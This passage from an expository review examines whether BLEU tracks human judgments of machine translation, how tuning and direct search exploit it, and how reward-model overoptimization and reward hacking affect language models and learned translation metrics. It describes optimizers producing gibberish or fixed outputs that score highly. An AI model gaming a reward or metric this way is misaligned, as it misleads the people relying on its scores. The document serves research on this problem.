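*Correlating Automated and Human Assessments of Machine Translation Quality* (Coughlin, 2003) reports a larger set of early results from Microsoft, comparing BLEU with 124 human evaluations collected over two years. Raters scored translations, mostly of computer manuals and support documents, from 1 to 4. The correlation across all the evaluations was 0.81, even though most of them covered only 250 sentences and the sentences kept changing. BLEU did better when two systems had translated the same sentences, giving the higher score to the system that raters preferred in 59 of 62 cases. In two of the three exceptions, the average ratings differed by less than 0.01.

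Almost certainly, nobody had tuned these systems to BLEU. Och published MERT only in 2003, Microsoft's own system did not rely on n-gram matching, and Coughlin presumed that the commercial systems weren't fundamentally statistical either. So BLEU could rank systems accurately before it became a target, though not in every case. Its correlation with the human ratings was −0.13 for French–English translations of Canadian parliamentary debates, based on only eight evaluations.

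### The 2005 NIST evaluation

Two years after MERT appeared, BLEU's ranking of the seven Arabic–English entries in the NIST evaluation differed greatly from the human ranking. Callison-Burch and colleagues report the results as R² (the square of Pearson's correlation), the share of the variation in human ratings that BLEU accounts for.

| Entries | R² for adequacy | R² for fluency |
|---|---|---|
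| All seven | 0.14 | 0.002 |
| The six fully automatic systems | 0.87 | 0.742 |

One entry, which came first in the human ranking and sixth by BLEU, accounted for the difference. It was not fully automatic. English speakers working without the Arabic text chose among machine translations of each phrase and then edited the result.

One sentence shows how BLEU missed the improvement. In the reference, Iran had announced that its foreign minister, Kharazi, would boycott a conference after Jordan's king accused Iran of meddling in Iraq. The edited translation conveyed all this, and two judges gave it a 5 and a 4 for both adequacy and fluency. The translation from the system BLEU ranked second left out that Kharazi was staying away, and it got a 3 and a 2 on both. Yet it matched more single words than the edited version (27 to 24), though fewer four-word sequences (10 to 12). The edited version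 had "will not attend" where the reference had "would boycott", and "interfering" for "meddling".

For the six automatic systems, the R² values correspond to correlations of 0.93 for adequacy and 0.86 for fluency. Researchers had used MERT to tune most of these systems to BLEU, so BLEU could evidently still rank systems tuned to it.

The edited entry is harder to interpret. BLEU would probably have underrated it even against untuned systems, because the editors were trying to write readable English and nothing in that task would lead them to the references' exact wording. Its low score therefore doesn't by itself show that tuning inflated the automatic systems' scores.

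### A bias toward statistical systems

Callison-Burch and colleagues tested statistical systems against Systran, a commercial rule-based system, to see whether BLEU could compare different kinds of systems. They trained a French–English statistical system on the proceedings of the European Parliament, with 14 to 15 million words in each language, and tuned it with MERT. They then trained versions on less data and selected one trained on 1/64 of the data, because its BLEU score was close to Systran's but still higher.

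Three judges rated 300 sentences from each of the three systems. They rated Systran far above the small statistical system, although the small system had a slightly higher BLEU score.

This result fits the view that tuning inflated BLEU scores, since nobody had tuned Systran to BLEU. However, Callison-Burch and colleagues mention MERT only for the full statistical system, so it isn't clear whether they tuned the small one, which contrasts most clearly with Systran.

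The statistical systems also had the advantage of learning from the same kind of text as the test set. *Manual and Automatic Evaluation of Machine Translation between European Languages* (Koehn and Monz, 2006) describes a competition that used the same parliamentary proceedings, along with a surprise test on newspaper-style commentary. On the commentary, the average BLEU score fell from 26.6 to 20.4 and average adequacy from 3.58 to 3.08. Systran's system, which had not been adapted to parliamentary text, was the only one that didn't do considerably worse. A system trained on parliamentary debates learns the usual translations of their stock phrases, which the references often contain, and Systran had no such help in the test by Callison-Burch and colleagues.

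Signs of the bias also appeared before researchers used MERT. Coughlin reported "very preliminary evidence" that statistical systems got higher BLEU scores than other systems with similar human ratings. A 2002 DARPA workshop had found a similar difference in NIST scores and attributed it to how systems handled capital letters.

The 1994 DARPA data provide a clearer case. Of the four systems that Babych and Hartley scored, Candide was statistical and the other three used hand-built linguistic knowledge. The evaluation was eight years before BLEU existed, so nobody could have tuned Candide to it. In the table, BLEU scores run from 0 to 100 and human ratings from 0 to 1.

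| System | Type | BLEU | Adequacy | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Systran | Rule-based | 40.0 | 0.789 | 0.508 |
| Candide | Statistical | 35.6 | 0.677 | 0.455 |
| Globalink | Rule-based | 32.0 | 0.710 | 0.381 |
| Metal | Rule-based | 30.0 | 0.718 | 0.382 |

Candide had the second-highest BLEU score and the lowest adequacy. A straight line fitted to the three rule-based systems predicts an adequacy of about 0.75 for a system with Candide's BLEU score. Candide's actual rating was 0.075 lower, almost as much as the difference between the best and worst rule-based systems. For fluency, the same method predicts 0.445, close to the actual 0.455.

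BLEU could overrate a statistical system even without tuning, probably because both work with short word sequences. The system's language model favors common sequences, which are likely to appear in the reference translations whether or not the output has the right content.

Babych and Hartley give an example from a news report about 38 company heads under investigation. Systran's and Candide's translations matched the same number of words in a human translation, but only Systran's matched "heads" and "confrontation". Candide's matched "case" and "had" instead, and described the people as "thirty-eight counts of company". When Babych and Hartley gave more weight to words characteristic of a text and measured how many of them each system reproduced, the correlation with adequacy rose from 0.59 to about 0.91. With only four systems, even that correlation isn't quite statistically significant.

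Tuning may still have made the bias worse. BLEU scores were about right for Candide's fluency, but in the later test they were too low for both Systran's fluency and its adequacy. Tuning could explain the difference, but the parliamentary training text could explain it equally well.

To separate the two, researchers would have needed to rate a rule-based system and two copies of a statistical system, one tuned to BLEU and one not. If tuning raised the statistical system's BLEU score as much as it raised the score of Och's system, but helped readers little, it would have added several points to the statistical system's unfair advantage over the rule-based one.

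### The workshop years

The longest series of correlations comes from the Workshop on Machine Translation, whose organizers compared automatic metrics with human rankings of the competing systems each year. In Callison-Burch, Koehn and colleagues (2010), *Findings of the 2010 Joint Workshop on Statistical Machine Translation*, BLEU's Spearman correlation with the human rankings averaged 0.89 for translation into English and 0.80 out of English. MERT was seven years old by then, and BLEU was still its usual target.

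For translation into English, 22 of the 27 other metrics had an average at least as high as BLEU's, and the best reached 0.94. As with METEOR, it's unclear how much of their advantage came from systems usually being tuned to BLEU instead.

The NIST score is a fairer comparison because its formula is very similar to BLEU's but far fewer researchers tuned to it. Its averages were 0.87 into English and 0.81 out of English, almost the same as BLEU's. That counts against the idea that tuning harmed BLEU in particular, but tuning could still have harmed both metrics, since weights that exploit a weakness in one would often exploit it in the other. The two metrics had a correlation of 0.993 in Coughlin's data.

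These correlations also depend on how the organizers turn individual judgments into a ranking. In the first version of the 2010 results, BLEU's average correlations were only 0.70 and 0.47. That version ranked systems by the number of comparisons they had won or tied, while the revised version used the percentage, which is fairer to systems that judges saw less often. The new ranking method may explain much of the difference between the two versions, since nearly every metric's correlation rose.

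*A Structured Review of the Validity of BLEU* (Reiter, 2018) collected 284 correlations between BLEU and human evaluations from 34 papers. Reiter compares BLEU to a surrogate endpoint in medicine, such as the amount of virus in an AIDS patient's blood, which researchers measure instead of waiting to see whether a drug prolongs life. German regulators consider such a measure meaningful only if reliable studies show a correlation of at least 0.7 with the real outcome. Most of BLEU's correlations met that standard for whole translation systems, but they were poor for individual texts and for programs that generate text without translating.

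The review includes every workshop from 2007 to 2016. The figures below are for news translation between German and English. The 2010 figures come from the revised results, but Reiter used the preliminary figures, 0.52 and 0.39.

| Year | Type | German–English | English–German |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 | Spearman | 0.40 | 0.26 |
| 2008 | Spearman | 0.12 | 0.58 |
| 2009 | Spearman | 0.41 | −0.43 |
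| 2010 | Spearman | 0.89 | 0.66 |
| 2011 | Spearman | 0.48 | 0.44 |
| 2012 | Spearman | 0.67 | 0.22 |
| 2013 | Spearman | 0.90 | 0.83 |
| 2014 | Pearson | 0.83 | 0.22 |
| 2015 | Pearson | 0.86 | 0.57 |
| 2016 | Pearson | 0.88 | 0.78 |

The average correlation for German–English rose from about 0.50 in the first six years to 0.87 in the last four, and the average for English–German rose from about 0.29 to 0.60. These correlations should have fallen if years of selecting systems by BLEU had gradually made it a less reliable measure. But MERT was already in wide use in 2007, so the series has no years without tuning to serve as a baseline. The organizers also switched from Spearman's correlation to Pearson's in 2014, which can make a large difference.

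Reiter is more concerned that the figures vary widely for nearly the same task. In 2009, BLEU tended to rank English–German systems in the opposite order to people. Differences in technology could be one cause, since at least some of these competitions included rule-based systems. Reiter could not test this because many papers don't report what kinds of systems were evaluated. Reiter concludes that BLEU is suitable for checking ideas during development but should not be the main evidence in a scientific paper.

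### How weak systems raise a correlation

High correlations also say less than they seem to when the systems differ widely in quality. Suppose that six systems enter a competition, with these invented scores:

| System | Human adequacy rating | BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3.8 | 30 |
| B | 3.7 | 31 |
| C | 3.6 | 32 |
| D | 3.5 | 33 |
| E | 2.5 | 20 |
| F | 2.0 | 15 |

BLEU ranks the four best systems in reverse order, with the worst of them first, so the rank correlation among them is −1. Yet Pearson's correlation for all six systems is 0.96, because it depends mostly on the large gap between the four good systems and the two bad ones. Spearman's correlation ignores the size of the gap and is only 0.43. Someone who saw only the 0.96 might wrongly trust BLEU to identify the best system.

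*Tangled up in BLEU* (Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn, 2020) showed that outlying systems inflate correlations in this way in the workshop's own data, and that small differences in BLEU are weak evidence of which system people would prefer. A few weak entries had the same effect in the 2015 tuning contest. Outliers raise a correlation when they get very low scores from both people and BLEU, but they can lower it when the two scores conflict, as happened with the human-edited entry in 2005.

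Competing systems were often very close in quality. In the 2006 competition, according to Koehn and Monz, BLEU scores differed significantly for about three quarters of the pairs of systems, but human ratings differed significantly for only half. This was partly because BLEU covered 3,064 sentences, while judges rated 300 to 400 per system. With half as many judgments, people could have separated only about 40 percent of the pairs. When the human ranking is itself uncertain, even a perfect metric won't match it exactly, so some of the low correlations in the workshop series may reflect too few judgments.

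### The limits of the record

The human ratings have another weakness, which would make BLEU look better than it is. Coughlin concludes that the raters in the Microsoft evaluations behaved like "expensive, slow versions of BLEU". They had no context or technical expertise, and they compared each translation with a single reference. They seldom gave a perfect score to anything that didn't match the reference word for word. Among the English–Spanish sentences with a perfect average, 69 percent were identical to the reference, and in the parliamentary debates the figure was 81 percent.

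If judges also reward the reference's wording, a system can score higher with both BLEU and the judges without becoming more useful to readers who have no reference. In the NIST evaluation, judges rated fluency before they saw a reference, and BLEU did correlate less with fluency than with adequacy, but six systems are too few to support a firm conclusion. None of the studies in Reiter's review measured how well translations served people who needed them.

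Even with ideal judges, these correlations could reveal only severe damage from tuning. Suppose that the systems' true quality, expressed in BLEU points, has a standard deviation of $\sigma_q$, that ordinary noise in the scores has one of $\sigma_n$, and that tuning gives each system some unearned points, which vary between systems with a standard deviation of $\sigma_g$. If the three are independent, the correlation between BLEU and quality is

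$$r = \frac{\sigma_q}{\sqrt{\sigma_q^2 + \sigma_n^2 + \sigma_g^2}}$$

Only the differences in unearned points between systems enter the formula.

If quality has a standard deviation of 4 points and noise has a standard deviation of 2, the correlation between BLEU and quality is 0.89 without tuning. If tuning then adds an average of 3 unearned points, with a standard deviation of 1.5, the correlation falls only to 0.85. BLEU now overstates the typical system by 3 points, though, which is more than the improvement most papers claimed. The correlation would fall below 0.5 only if the standard deviation of the unearned points were more than about 6.6.

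A loss that large should have shown up among the tuned systems of 2005 and in the 2010 averages, and it didn't, so BLEU did not collapse as a way of ranking statistical systems. The results can't rule out a moderate loss, because no competition included a control group of similar systems that nobody had tuned to BLEU. The correlations are also too noisy to reveal a drop from 0.89 to 0.85. For six systems, as in 2005, a correlation of 0.93 has a 95 percent confidence interval from about 0.50 to 0.99, and the workshop's German–English figures ranged from 0.12 to 0.90 within a decade.

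## What happened when BLEU was optimized much harder

Ordinary tuning adjusted only a few weights, so it could choose only among the translations those weights produced. In *Climbing Mount BLEU*, Smith, Hardmeier and Tiedemann (2016) removed that restriction and searched directly for translations with high BLEU scores. They began with a normal phrase-based German–English system trained on 1.5 million sentences from the European Parliament. MERT had tuned its weights to BLEU. The system translated 52 news documents containing 3,052 sentences.

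A program then made random changes to each translated document. It could substitute another translation from the system's table of phrase pairs, swap two phrases, move a group of phrases, or divide the German sentence into phrases differently. After each change it computed the document's BLEU score against the human reference, and it kept the change only if the score rose. It did not use the language model or the other features. The program tried up to 2^25 (about 34 million) changes per document.

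The mean BLEU score rose from 19.3 to 50.4. The researchers then compared unlabeled copies of the two versions of 100 sentences. They judged the original better in 59 cases and the BLEU-optimized version better in 23, with 18 ties. Sentences that got worse often got much worse, while most improvements were slight.

A split of 59 to 23 would almost never arise by chance, but the judges were the researchers themselves, and scrambled output is easy to recognize even without a label. They also used the first 100 sentences of the test set, which probably came from only two or three documents. They report seeing the same pattern in the rest of the test set and in other languages, and the translations they give as examples are bad enough that independent judges would probably have agreed.

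### How the search gained its matches

One German sentence says that certain measures partly undermine the democratic system of the USA.

| Version | Text | BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| Reference | in this sense, the measures will partially undermine the american democratic system. | 1 |
| Original output | in this sense, undermine these measures in the democratic system of the united states. | 0.21 |
| After the search | the democratic system in this sense, the measures partially undermine the american. | 0.58 |

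The original is poor, since it makes the measures the thing undermined, but a patient reader can work out the meaning. The optimized version makes no sense. Its matches with the reference increased at every length:

| n-gram length | Original output | After the search |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 of 16 | 13 of 14 |
| 2 | 4 of 15 | 9 of 13 |
| 3 | 2 of 14 | 6 of 12 |
| 4 | 1 of 13 | 4 of 11 |

Many of the new matches come from "partially undermine the american", which needs "democratic system" after it to mean anything. BLEU still gives the fragment full credit. The original's "of the united states" is a correct translation but matches almost nothing.

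BLEU does not score the gibberish above a good translation here. "In this sense, the measures partially undermine the american democratic system" would have scored 0.79, but either the phrase table could not produce that sentence or the search missed it.

Some of the nonsense probably arose because the system had to translate every German word, even when the translation matched nothing in the reference. In one sentence about a risk factor, the original output correctly had "other types of cancer", while the reference had only "others". The search reproduced the reference word for word, then put "cancers" after the full stop.

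Smith and colleagues also started the search from random translations, with a mean BLEU score of 3.6. It ended at 50.2, almost the same as before, with similar nonsense. To find out why it stopped near 50, they replaced the human references with random translations that the system itself had generated, so that the phrase table was certain to contain the right pieces. The search then reached 98.4. This showed that the search method worked well and had fallen short of the human references mainly because the system lacked suitable phrases. A score of 100 would have meant a good translation, but the system could reach only about 50, and gibberish could score that high.

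When the search started from random translations, it may have improved them slightly. The researchers cite as evidence that the system's own model gave the final versions slightly better scores. When the search started from the tuned system's output, the model scores fell as BLEU rose. Nobody judged translations from partway through either search, so we don't know whether quality first improved and then declined, or at what BLEU score it began to fall.

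If we treat the tuned system as the base policy, this result fits Laidlaw and colleagues' definition of reward hacking, because the search made the translations worse.

### The search saw the test references

The main objection is that the search consulted the references for the sentences it was translating, which an ordinary system can't do. A tuned system has used only the references for its development set and must translate new text without any. Smith, Hardmeier and Tiedemann raise this objection in *BLEU Is Not the Colour*, an earlier account of the same work. They had hoped to find good translations to use as targets in tuning, but with a million proposed changes per document, BLEU rose from 19.4 to 47.8 and the translations got worse. They left open whether anyone could tune a system to produce bad translations with high BLEU scores without access to the references.

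The experiment shows that the same phrase table could produce both the tuned system's mostly intelligible output, at about 19 BLEU, and a great deal of gibberish at about 50. It doesn't show that MERT damaged translations. The tuned system avoided the gibberish because it chose translations using its own features, under one set of weights; BLEU did nothing to prevent it. Smith and colleagues think the usual features make a system unlikely to produce such gibberish, but they warn that blindly tuning weights to BLEU could bring it closer to doing so.

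### How much tuning can learn from the references

A rough calculation shows how different the two kinds of optimization are. Suppose a program tries N settings of the weights, chosen in advance, and keeps the one with the highest BLEU score on the development set. The references affect the final system only by determining which setting wins, so

$$\text{information drawn from the references} \le \log_2 N \text{ bits}$$

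For a million settings, the limit is about 20 bits, or the answers to 20 yes-or-no questions. With a development set of a thousand sentences, that is 0.02 bits per sentence. The 20 bits are only enough to record whether the reference uses "presidency" or "chair" in about 20 places, if the two words are equally likely.

The figure of a million is arbitrary, but the limit stays low even with a much larger number. Twenty weights with a thousand possible values each have 10^60 settings, which raises the limit to about 200 bits, or 0.2 bits per sentence. Choosing freely among 1,024 candidates for each sentence, as in the experiment by Och and colleagues, can extract 10 bits per sentence from the references. In the search by Smith and colleagues, the program checked every proposed change against the references and got a yes or no, up to 34 million times per document. Most of the answers were presumably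 "no" and carried little information, but the program could keep extracting more for as long as it ran.

Twenty bits can still inflate a score somewhat. If BLEU is treated as an average of sentence scores with a standard deviation of 15 points under any one setting, the average over a thousand sentences has a standard deviation of about 0.5 from the luck of which sentences were chosen. If a million settings (about twenty bits) were equally good and their luck were independent, the best-looking one would appear about 2.3 points better than it was, compared with the 31 points that the direct search gained. But neighboring settings produce nearly the same translations, so the inflation should be smaller. It would also disappear on new text, which makes it overfitting.

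This limit applies only to fitting particular references. Tuning a few weights can still exploit a general flaw in a metric, as happened with the ranking version of METEOR. But the fragments in the gibberish that Smith and colleagues found depend on the wording of each reference, so no single setting of 20 weights could reproduce them across a whole test set.

A few weights can produce gibberish of another kind. Chiang found that negative weights on the language models and phrase probabilities led to extremely long, disfluent output. But output padded with unmatched words has low precision, so tuning to BLEU does not favor it.

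### Training toward the best-scoring translation

Some researchers worked between these extremes, with systems that had thousands or millions of weights. Instead of MERT, they used methods that correct the weights one sentence at a time. The simplest, the perceptron, compares the features of the system's current output with those of a target translation:

$$w \leftarrow w + h(\text{target}) - h(\text{output})$$

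The update raises the weights of features that are stronger in the target and lowers the weights of features that are stronger in the output. The method needs a target that the system can produce, and often the system can't produce the human reference. An obvious substitute is the oracle translation, the one with the highest BLEU score of all those the system can produce.

*An End-to-End Discriminative Approach to Machine Translation* (Liang, Bouchard-Côté and colleagues, 2006) compared cautious and ambitious training targets for a French–English system. The cautious target was the translation with the best BLEU score from a short list of the system's top-ranked translations. The ambitious target was the exact reference translation, and training skipped sentences where the system couldn't produce it. A hybrid used the reference where possible and the cautious target elsewhere. The table gives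 BLEU on text not used for training.

| Training target | Phrases stay in French order | Neighboring phrases may swap |
|---|---|---|
| Exact reference | 34.3 | 33.5 |
| Best candidate on the system's list | 34.6 | 34.7 |
| Hybrid | 34.5 | 33.6 |

The choice of target made little difference when phrases stayed in a fixed order. When neighboring phrases could swap, the system had more ways to reach the reference, and aiming for it gave a BLEU score more than a point lower than aiming for the cautious target. On the training text, though, aiming for the exact reference gave a BLEU score of 80, compared with 40 for the cautious target. The hybrid learned from as many sentences as the cautious method did, so a shortage of examples doesn't explain the difference.

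Liang and colleagues blame good translations that the system reached through incorrect steps. Chiang gives an example, an Arabic sentence that literally says a piece of salted biscuit, a "pretzel", blocked someone's throat. The reference translation is "A pretzel, a salted biscuit, became lodged in his throat." A system could match it perfectly using one faulty rule that translates the Arabic for "blocked piece of" as "a pretzel" and another that translates "pretzel" as "became lodged in". Training toward that match strengthens both rules, so the system may wrongly produce "a pretzel" when it translates "blocked piece of" in other sentences.

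In *Online Learning Methods For Discriminative Training of Phrase Based Statistical Machine Translation*, Arun and Koehn (2007) trained Czech–English systems with millions of features and no language model, some toward oracle translations and others toward the best candidates on the system's own lists. The oracles scored about 60 BLEU, while the best listed candidates scored 47 at first and 55 after three rounds. Yet the systems trained toward the oracles scored about 25 on the test set, compared with 27.4 for those trained toward the listed candidates.

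Part of the problem was that the systems learned to produce short output from oracles that were about 10 percent shorter than the references. Arun and Koehn suspect that the oracles were short because of the sentence-by-sentence version of BLEU used to choose them. Much of the matching wording did not carry over to new text, but the short length did, and the brevity penalty lowered the score there.

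Yu, Huang and colleagues (2013) dispute that ambitious targets are harmful. In *Max-Violation Perceptron and Forced Decoding for Scalable MT Training*, they trained systems toward exact references with over 20 million features and beat MERT by up to 2.0 BLEU points on test text. They attribute the earlier failure to search errors. A system builds its translation piece by piece and discards partial versions that score poorly. It may discard the beginning of the reference translation even though the finished version would have scored highest. In that case the weights contain no mistake to correct at the end of the sentence, and the usual update makes them worse. Yu and colleagues instead correct the weights at the point in the sentence where the reference's score has fallen furthest behind.

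Their success is consistent with the results of Smith and colleagues. An exact reference is a human translation, so at least its words are good. An oracle that falls short of the reference may be a collection of fragments, and Arun and Koehn got their worst results with those targets.

Chiang's solution was to choose targets that score well on both BLEU and the system's own model, which he calls "hope" translations:

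$$\text{target} = \arg\max_e \left[\text{score}(e) + \lambda \, B(e)\right]$$

Here B(e) measures how much candidate e would add to BLEU, and λ sets how much BLEU counts. With a very large λ, the choice would be the oracle, the candidate that adds most to BLEU. Chiang tried values from 0.2 to 5 and found that 1 worked well. Higher values gave better results early in training but worse ones by the end, though 0.2 also did poorly, perhaps because it needed more time. Smith and colleagues likewise suggest combining their search with the usual features to keep the search among better translations.

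The only harm seen in these training experiments was lower BLEU on new text, so this was a failure of learning rather than a case of Goodhart's law.

### Did the gains from thousands of features hold up?

Large feature sets raised BLEU on new text when researchers trained them carefully, but people might not have found the translations any better. In *11,001 New Features for Statistical Machine Translation* (2009), Chiang, Knight and Wang added features to two strong Chinese–English systems, one hierarchical and one based on English syntax. They used MERT to train the original features and MIRA to train the enlarged sets.

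| System | Features | BLEU on tuning text | BLEU on test text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical | 11 | 35.4 | 36.1 |
| Hierarchical | 61 | 36.6 | 37.3 |
| Hierarchical | 10,990 | 38.4 | 37.6 |
| Syntax-based | 25 | 38.6 | 39.5 |
| Syntax-based | 283 | 39.6 | 40.6 |

In the hierarchical system, the first 50 additional features and the switch to MIRA raised BLEU by 1.2 points on both the tuning and test texts. The next 10,929 features added 1.8 points on the tuning text but only 0.3 on the test text, so most of this later gain was evidently specific to the tuning references. The earlier limit on information doesn't rule this out, because 10,990 weights with a thousand possible values each can hold about 55 bits for every sentence in the tuning set.

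Liang and colleagues' French–English system shows how closely so many weights can fit individual sentences. It had about 1.5 million features for particular words and phrases, and the ten most extreme weights all traced back to one question, "y a-t-il des observations ?" The system translated this as "are there any of comments ?" without those features and as "are there any comments ?" with them. This was an improvement, but the weights could presumably have fit a reference's quirks just as closely.

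There is little evidence that readers benefited from the Chinese–English features. Chiang and colleagues print eight examples from the syntax-based system. In one, "inspectors expelled by north korea" becomes "inspectors were expelled by north korea", and in another, the new version adds a "not" to a statement that people would feel the danger. Readers would care about both changes, but the researchers chose the examples themselves and reported no human ratings.

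The weights of the hierarchical system's word features are less reassuring. Each feature applies when a particular English word translates a particular Chinese word beside a certain neighbor. A surprising number of the heaviest weights were for features involving dates and bylines. News agencies write these in fixed formats, so a system that learns the format gains matches in every article, including new ones, without making the translation much more informative. That would be a general flaw of the kind the information limit doesn't rule out. But the original system may have garbled its dates, in which case the change helped readers too.

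Chiang later got a larger gain in an Arabic–English system with between 10,000 and 20,000 features. It scored 47.6 BLEU on the test set, compared with 45.2 for a small model tuned with MERT. He reported no human judgments either. In the 2015 tuning contest, the entry with sparse features scored lower than the standard one in both human judgments and BLEU.

Most systems never had this many adjustable weights. According to Neubig and Watanabe, no reliable way to set millions of weights had been widely demonstrated even by 2016.

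## How this compares with optimizing against a learned reward model

Most statistical translation systems had about twenty weights to tune. Developers of language models adjust billions, and they often train the model to score well with a reward model, a neural network that predicts which of two responses a person would prefer. They use reward models for the same reason researchers used BLEU, because asking people about every output is slow and expensive. Unlike BLEU, a reward model needs no reference text, and its scoring rule comes from training rather than a hand-written formula.

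### The rise and fall of the gold score

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how the quality of a language model's responses changes as their scores from a reward model rise. They needed far more judgments than they could buy from people, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. It labeled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the one it scored higher as better. The researchers used these labels to train smaller "proxy" reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a language model against a proxy and tracked the gold score.

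The experiments used two optimization methods. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n responses to a prompt and a program keeps the one with the highest proxy score. In reinforcement learning, training changes the language model's weights to make high-scoring responses more probable. With both methods, the proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose for a time and then fell.

To measure how far optimization had moved the language model, they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If π₀ gives the probability of each response y before optimization and π the probability afterward, then

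$$D_{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \sum_y \pi(y) \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}$$

This is the average, over the new model's responses, of the logarithm of how much more probable each has become. Suppose a model gives up nine tenths of its responses and becomes ten times as likely to give each of the rest. The divergence is then log 10, or about 2.3. Writing d for the square root of the divergence, Gao and colleagues found that these curves fit the gold score, measured from its starting value:

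$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

The constants α and β differ between the two methods and depend on the proxy. Roughly, α sets how fast quality rises at first, and β sets how strongly overoptimization reduces it.

For best-of-n, the slope of the curve is α − 2βd, which is zero at

$$d = \frac{\alpha}{2\beta}$$

The gold score at the peak is α²/(4β), and at twice that distance the entire gain is lost. For reinforcement learning, the same calculation gives a peak at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$.

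The divergence of best-of-n depends only on n. Rank all possible responses by proxy score, and let u be the share that score below a given response. For a single random response, u is spread evenly between 0 and 1. For the best of n it has density $n u^{n-1}$, and putting that into the definition gives

$$D_{KL} = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

With invented values of 1 for α and 0.25 for β, the peak is at d = 2. This is a divergence of 4, which corresponds to about 147 responses per prompt.

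| Responses per prompt (n) | KL divergence | d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.40 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 147 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

Most of the benefit comes from the first ten responses, and the later decline is slow. With these values, losing the whole gain would take about 24 million responses per prompt. Gao and colleagues chose their best-of-n formula after seeing results only up to n = 1,000, then tested it up to n = 60,000.

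Larger proxy reward models had a lower β, so a language model could be optimized further before quality fell. Training the proxies on more comparisons also helped, although those trained on fewer than about 2,000 were barely better than chance. Adding a KL divergence penalty to the reward helped no more than stopping training earlier would have. A larger language model gained less from optimization but overoptimized no more than a smaller one.

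If the proxy's errors had been ordinary noise, the gold score would have kept rising, but more slowly than the proxy score. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute the fall in the gold score mainly to extremal failure, in which the language model produces responses unlike those the proxy learned from. Their experiment can't show how people would have rated those responses, because the gold model is also a learned proxy for human preferences, and a response that exploits a flaw common to both models would look like an improvement.

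### What later work confirmed and revised

Overoptimization also occurs in methods that train a language model directly on preference data, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning curve also fits these methods' results well, with GPT-4's verdicts in place of the gold score. Correcting for response length did not remove the overoptimization.

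Gao and colleagues had no neat formula for the effect of more preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive one. In a simplified model where the quality of responses follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, they prove that

$$\text{gain in quality} \;\le\; \sigma\sqrt{2 \min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

Here K is the KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons and p is the share of all responses that suit a given prompt. Once K exceeds the logarithm, optimizing harder can't help, because the data contain too little information about which responses are better. This limit therefore grows with the amount of data, but very slowly. If p is 1, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises it by only 37 percent.

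They tested the formula with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, choosing among up to 8,192 responses per prompt. For the smallest proxy, the highest gold score reached at each data size closely followed the square root of log M (R² of 0.992). Plain log M fit nearly as well (0.990), so it is clearer that the growth was slow than exactly what form it took. The judge was again a model, and they did not train a language model against these proxies.

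In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) prove that with best-of-n and similar methods, true quality either keeps moving in one direction or changes direction exactly once. It can therefore improve steadily, or decline and then recover. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, overstates this theorem when it describes a rise followed by a decline as inevitable for a broad class of selection methods. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives an example of a wrong proxy that does no harm, one that adds the same constant to every true score. It still ranks every response correctly, so selecting by it can't lower quality.

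There are also ways to delay or avoid the fall. Khalaf and colleagues offer a procedure for finding the n at which quality peaks, though it requires some true scores. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) instead subtracts a penalty from the scores of responses that are unfamiliar to the reward model. On a set of school math problems, accuracy under ordinary best-of-n rose and then fell as n grew, but with the penalty it kept improving. Chiang's "hope" translations were an earlier form of the same restraint, balancing BLEU against the translation system's own score.

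### A translation for every occasion

Translation researchers have since built learned metrics such as BLEURT and COMET, which are neural networks trained on human ratings of translations. Their scores match human judgments better than BLEU's do, partly because they can give a high score to a correct translation that uses different words from the reference.

Yan, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *BLEURT Has Universal Translations*, tested how such metrics perform as targets. They trained ordinary neural translation systems, then continued the training separately on each of several metrics. For every sentence the system produced 12 candidate translations, and training made the higher-scoring ones more probable. (Researchers had already trained neural systems on BLEU this way and with reinforcement learning.)

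Training an English–German system on BLEURT made it produce a German hotel review regardless of the English input. The review begins "Lage vom Hotel war grundsätzlich bestens" (roughly, "location of the hotel was basically excellent") and then praises the staff. Its two most common versions made up 1,075 of the 3,003 translations in the test set. BLEURT gives the review 0.87 when the reference is "123" and 0.90 when the reference is "a". A German–English system trained on another metric, BARTScore, often just repeated the word "Mallorca!".

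The table shows how the English–German system's scores had changed by the time the metric used for training peaked. COMET scores can be negative, so they can fall by more than 100 percent.

| Trained on | Change in BLEU | Change in BLEURT | Change in COMET |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| COMET | −15% | +2% | +13% |
| BLEURT | −100% | +15% | −435% |
| BARTScore | −100% | −80% | −574% |

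Yan and colleagues attribute the hotel review to the many hotel reviews in the translation data. Systems can easily produce sentences that are frequent in their data, and BLEURT's training material came partly from similar sources. BARTScore relies on the probability a language model assigns to a text, which may explain its high scores for simple repetition. Combining the metric with the ordinary training objective, which rewards the exact words of the reference, made the systems more robust.

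BLEU can't fail in this way, since a hotel review has no n-grams in common with "123". But BLEU was hardly optimized in this experiment. The researchers had already used it to choose the best version of the starting system, and further training failed to raise the BLEU score. The zeros in BLEU's row are therefore not evidence that it withstood heavy optimization.

Not every learned metric fails when a system is trained on it. Training on COMET also raised scores on related learned metrics and produced no universal translations, and BLEURT worked well when the systems translated into English. Direct Quality Optimization, a method published in the *Proceedings of the Tenth Conference on Machine Translation*, trains a translation system on a learned quality metric, and human evaluation confirmed its gains.

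### Metric interference

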